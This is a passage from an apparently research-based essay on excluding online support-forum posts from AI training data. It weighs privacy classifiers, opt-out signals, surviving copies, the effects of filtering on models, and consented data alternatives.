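*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* reports unusually complete error rates for a disclosure classifier. The 2026 study used a language model to search more than 40,000 posts by AI agents for information about the agents' owners. When two of the researchers checked samples of the results, 12% of the high-confidence flags and 41% of the medium-confidence flags were wrong, and 1.7% of the unflagged posts contained a disclosure. At these rates, the classifier found about 93% of the disclosures across all the posts, and 22% of its flags were wrong. Acting only on the high-confidence flags would have missed about a third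 of the disclosures.

Older software did much worse. *Privacy in Crisis* (2020) used grammatical rules to find tweets in which people disclosed something about themselves. The rules found only 50.3% of the disclosures, although 92.5% of the tweets they flagged did contain one. Even 92.5% is unimpressive, because 86% of all the labelled tweets contained a disclosure, so flagging every tweet would have been right 86% of the time.

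Disclosures are much rarer on the web as a whole, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of web documents contain an intimate disclosure, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about documents with and without one. In a million documents, it would correctly flag 9,500 of the 10,000 that contain a disclosure. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 990,000, which is 49,500. The share of discarded documents that contain a disclosure is therefore

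9,500 / (9,500 + 49,500) ≈ 16%

The other 84% are harmless. The result depends heavily on how common disclosures are in the text being searched.

| Share of documents with a disclosure | Share of all documents discarded | Share of discarded documents that are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 36% | 37% | 9% |

The last row uses the rate that Jangra and colleagues found in their sample from members of r/lgbt. Most of the text that the classifier discards across the whole web is harmless, but it would be fairly accurate within a forum like that. A developer would therefore do better to exclude known support communities by name and use the classifier only on other forums.

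Support posts may also be harder to recognise than other subjects. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, filtered three subjects out of web text with a simple classifier that read the start of each document. The classifier could reduce Chinese text to 1% of its original amount, but astronomy only to 10%. Chinese text is easy to recognise by its characters, but a post about an overdose may contain only everyday words. Krsek and colleagues tested a detector with 19 categories of disclosure, but users wanted it to cover addiction and abuse as well, and to distinguish facts from hypothetical examples.

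### Who disappears when a filter is wrong

Discarding 5.9% of the web would probably do little harm if the classifier's mistakes were random. But a classifier that looks for people describing depression or abuse will mostly make mistakes on similar text, such as a charity's advice page or a newspaper column by someone with bipolar disorder.

Filters against harmful content have already had a similar effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content but made groups vulnerable to discrimination even more under-represented in the data. This can happen partly because unwanted words often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping whole documents also removes good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level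 data filtering*, cite Dodge and colleagues' 2021 study of C4, the cleaned part of Common Crawl, for this finding.

A privacy filter could also remove what the people it should protect write about themselves. It would flag a gay teenager's account of coming out to his parents, but probably not a stranger's article about gay teenagers. A model trained on the remaining text would learn about people like him mainly from what others write. Excluding support communities by name has this effect too, but the developer can at least see which communities are missing and look for other text by the same kinds of people.

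Rathi and Radford tried a narrower method that hides only the words about an unwanted subject. When they removed medicine from training data while trying to keep biology, this method damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than dropping whole documents did. A developer using it on support forum posts could hide a poster's diagnosis and keep the reassuring reply, but the model would then learn the reassurance without the diagnosis it responded to.

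### Signals from the communities themselves

With opt-out signals, developers don't have to guess which sites object, but few sites publish one. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked more than 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as others. Lawenda did not examine forums separately, but small volunteer-run forums are probably less likely than most sites to have a signal.

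When a company that hosts or builds websites switched the opt-out on by default, 60–95% of its customers' sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, introduced a default that allows search engines but refuses AI training. The new line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, apparently through a single update.

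The makers of forum software could do the same. This default would suit Ruth's forum, because new mothers could still find it by searching, and administrators who wanted to allow training could change the setting. The default would not help subreddits, because their moderators don't control Reddit's robots.txt.

Opt-outs also work only if crawlers choose to obey them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites research in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. But Common Crawl applies an opt-out only when it visits a site, so its older collections still contain pages from sites that have since opted out. Developers can fix this by checking old text against current opt-outs, as Fan and colleagues and the makers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) did.

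### Copies that stay behind

Removing a site does not remove the copies of its text elsewhere. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words or tokens with *New York Times* articles. Such documents made up 0.354% of their original dataset and 0.267% after they removed every site that had opted out, including the newspaper's own. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

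Excluding a list of forums from the training data would not remove copies of their posts on other sites. Most support posts attract far less attention than a newspaper article, but the ones that spread can be the most painful. A news site may quote a thread about an affair at length, and researchers may share a dataset containing the same thread on an unrelated site.

Research datasets also stay in use after a platform changes its rules. Reddit restricted access to its data in 2023, but *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes training part of a model on the Reddit posts collected for Dolma. Marosi and Antal used a version of Dolma in 2026, more than three years after the last of its Reddit posts were collected.

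A developer could use deduplication tools to find many copies of an excluded forum's posts, then delete every matching passage rather than keep one copy of each. A journalist's paraphrase of a post would not match, so it would remain in the training data. The developer would first have to collect the forum's posts, which its members may not want, but could keep only numerical signatures of the posts and discard the text.

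### What models lose when a subject disappears

Removing nearly everything about a subject from the training data severely damages a model's knowledge of that subject. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of educational web text and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the researchers hid individual medical words, the models' answers to common health questions were at most a tenth as correct as an ordinary model's, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Dropping whole documents did less harm. Performance on unrelated subjects barely changed.

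*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether models trained on filtered data lack the removed knowledge or just struggle with the test format. A model trained without biology that could be misused and an unfiltered model were both given practice with multiple-choice questions. Both improved by only about two percentage points on the biology test, and the filtered model still scored well below the unfiltered one.

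Leaving out support communities would be a much smaller change, because medical guidance, charities' websites, novels and memoirs would stay in the data and the model could still learn what postnatal depression is. Fan and colleagues' experiments are a closer comparison, because they removed particular publishers and kept what others had written on the same subjects. Respecting opt-outs removed 8% of their training text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 42.8% on ten general tests after this filtering and 42.5% without it. Removing the listed news publishers as well took out about 4% more of the text, and the average was 42.6%.

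Medicine was the main exception. When Fan and colleagues trained a model further with text from medical sites that had opted out, its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on questions about public health and science. These gains are small and came from specialist sites rather than forums.

Marosi and Antal's experiments also suggest that models can learn much of a missing skill from other text. They trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check. When a player in a new game was in check, these models picked the move actually played from the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with ordinary training. But they were much less reliable at recognising which moves were legal. In a test using pairs of positions, where one move was legal only in the first position and another only in the second,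 they preferred the legal move both times in 65–78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for the ordinary models.

A model trained without support posts might have a similar weakness, although chess is very different from a conversation about suicide. The model might learn from clinical text how to reassure a mother who has intrusive thoughts, but fail to recognise those thoughts when she says she keeps "seeing" the baby fall.

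None of these experiments removed support communities. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on Dolma with and without its Reddit posts. They mainly measured accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, none of which tests how well a model comforts people. They planned to release all the models, so other researchers could compare how the two sets respond to people in distress. That first test would take little compute, but it would show the effect of removing all of Reddit, not just support communities, and models this small may respond badly even when trained on the Reddit posts.

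### What people seeking help might lose

It is still unclear whether forum text makes chatbots better at support. Kim and colleagues' model, which had extra training on r/SuicideWatch, did only about as well as a general model without that training.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared advice from chatbots and forum members. They took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, where people ask how to build better habits. For each, they collected the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. People who give advice at work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, judged the answers without knowing where each came from. They ranked both models' answers above the top-rated comments, and the gap grew when they considered long-term benefit.

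This shows that two general models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, could write better advice than popular comments on everyday problems. The researchers excluded posts about self-harm and acute crises, so the result is little evidence of how the models would do on r/SuicideWatch. It also can't show where the models' ability came from. They may have learned it partly from Reddit, possibly from some of the same threads.

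A second experiment gives some reason to value what forum members write. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise human comments and its own. The judges most often chose revised human comments as the best overall, although they thought revised AI comments would do more good in the long run. Members may contribute experience that a model can organise but would not have thought of. However, the model was given the comments when it wrote each answer, so the experiment doesn't show that training on them would have the same benefit.

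Forum advice could also teach a model mistakes. Members vote for replies they like, and a kind reply can still be medically wrong. On Ruth's forum, a member might recommend stopping an antidepressant suddenly because that worked for her, and ten grateful replies would make the advice look sound. In Kim and colleagues' study, raters scored r/SuicideWatch members' replies well below the models' replies for safety. No experiment seems to have traced a chatbot's bad advice to forum text, so this harm is as uncertain as the benefit.

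If the posts do help, their main value may be in the questions. A developer can hire clinicians to write good answers, but it is harder to invent the thousands of ways frightened people describe what is happening to them.

### Text that people chose to give

A developer could ask people for text instead. On one forum in Lobban and colleagues' study, just over half of the posts were by users who chose to share them with researchers. Fewer would probably agree to AI training, but a developer might not need many. Marosi and Antal trained 12 small models without text about astronomy, Chinese or the programming language Rust, then restored the missing text. Eleven of them closed half the gap in accuracy after seeing 1.9–7.5% as much text on the subject as an ordinary model had needed to reach the same level. A 7-billion-parameter model needed 2.1% for Rust, and the researchers found more generally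 that a missing skill took less training to add as models improved.

If support worked the same way, even a small collection of freely given posts could replace much of what a developer lost by excluding forums. This is a hopeful guess, because the experiments measured how well models predicted specialist words. Closing the second half of the gap would take more text. People who agree to share their posts may also differ from those who don't. Someone who has recovered and wants to help others may say yes, while someone still hiding her illness from a violent partner would probably say no, and the model would learn less about how people in her situation ask for help.

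Ruth can consent for herself but not for Jo. A developer could reduce this problem by asking people to write new accounts for the purpose. Ruth would then know who was going to use the text and could leave Jo out, or ask her first.

Published accounts are another option. A woman who writes a memoir or a charity article about her postnatal depression intends strangers to read it, and an editor may have asked whether her family minds. But she usually writes after recovering, when she knows what was wrong. Forum members often write before they know, and people often talk to chatbots in the same state. Published accounts might therefore teach a model more about how the illness unfolds than about how to recognise its first signs. They also rarely include replies, so a charity could pay people who have had the illness to write realistic questions and have trained volunteers answer them. Artificial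 posts made with differential privacy could add variety, though they tend to leave out rare experiences.

*FlexOlmo* offers a way to train a model on donated posts and still be able to remove them later. Each dataset owner trains a separate part of the model on its data, and the developer combines the parts. If an owner later withdraws its data, the developer can remove that part without retraining the rest. The researchers trained a separate part on Reddit posts but tested removal only with the news part. After they removed it, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well as before on other tasks.

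The model can still reproduce text while the part trained on that text is in use. When the *FlexOlmo* team gave the combined model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, it reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had not trained on them. The team recommends differential privacy for sensitive data. As with private fine-tuning, these protections don't cover what the rest of the model learned from a web crawl, so the developer would also need to exclude Ruth's forum from the crawl.
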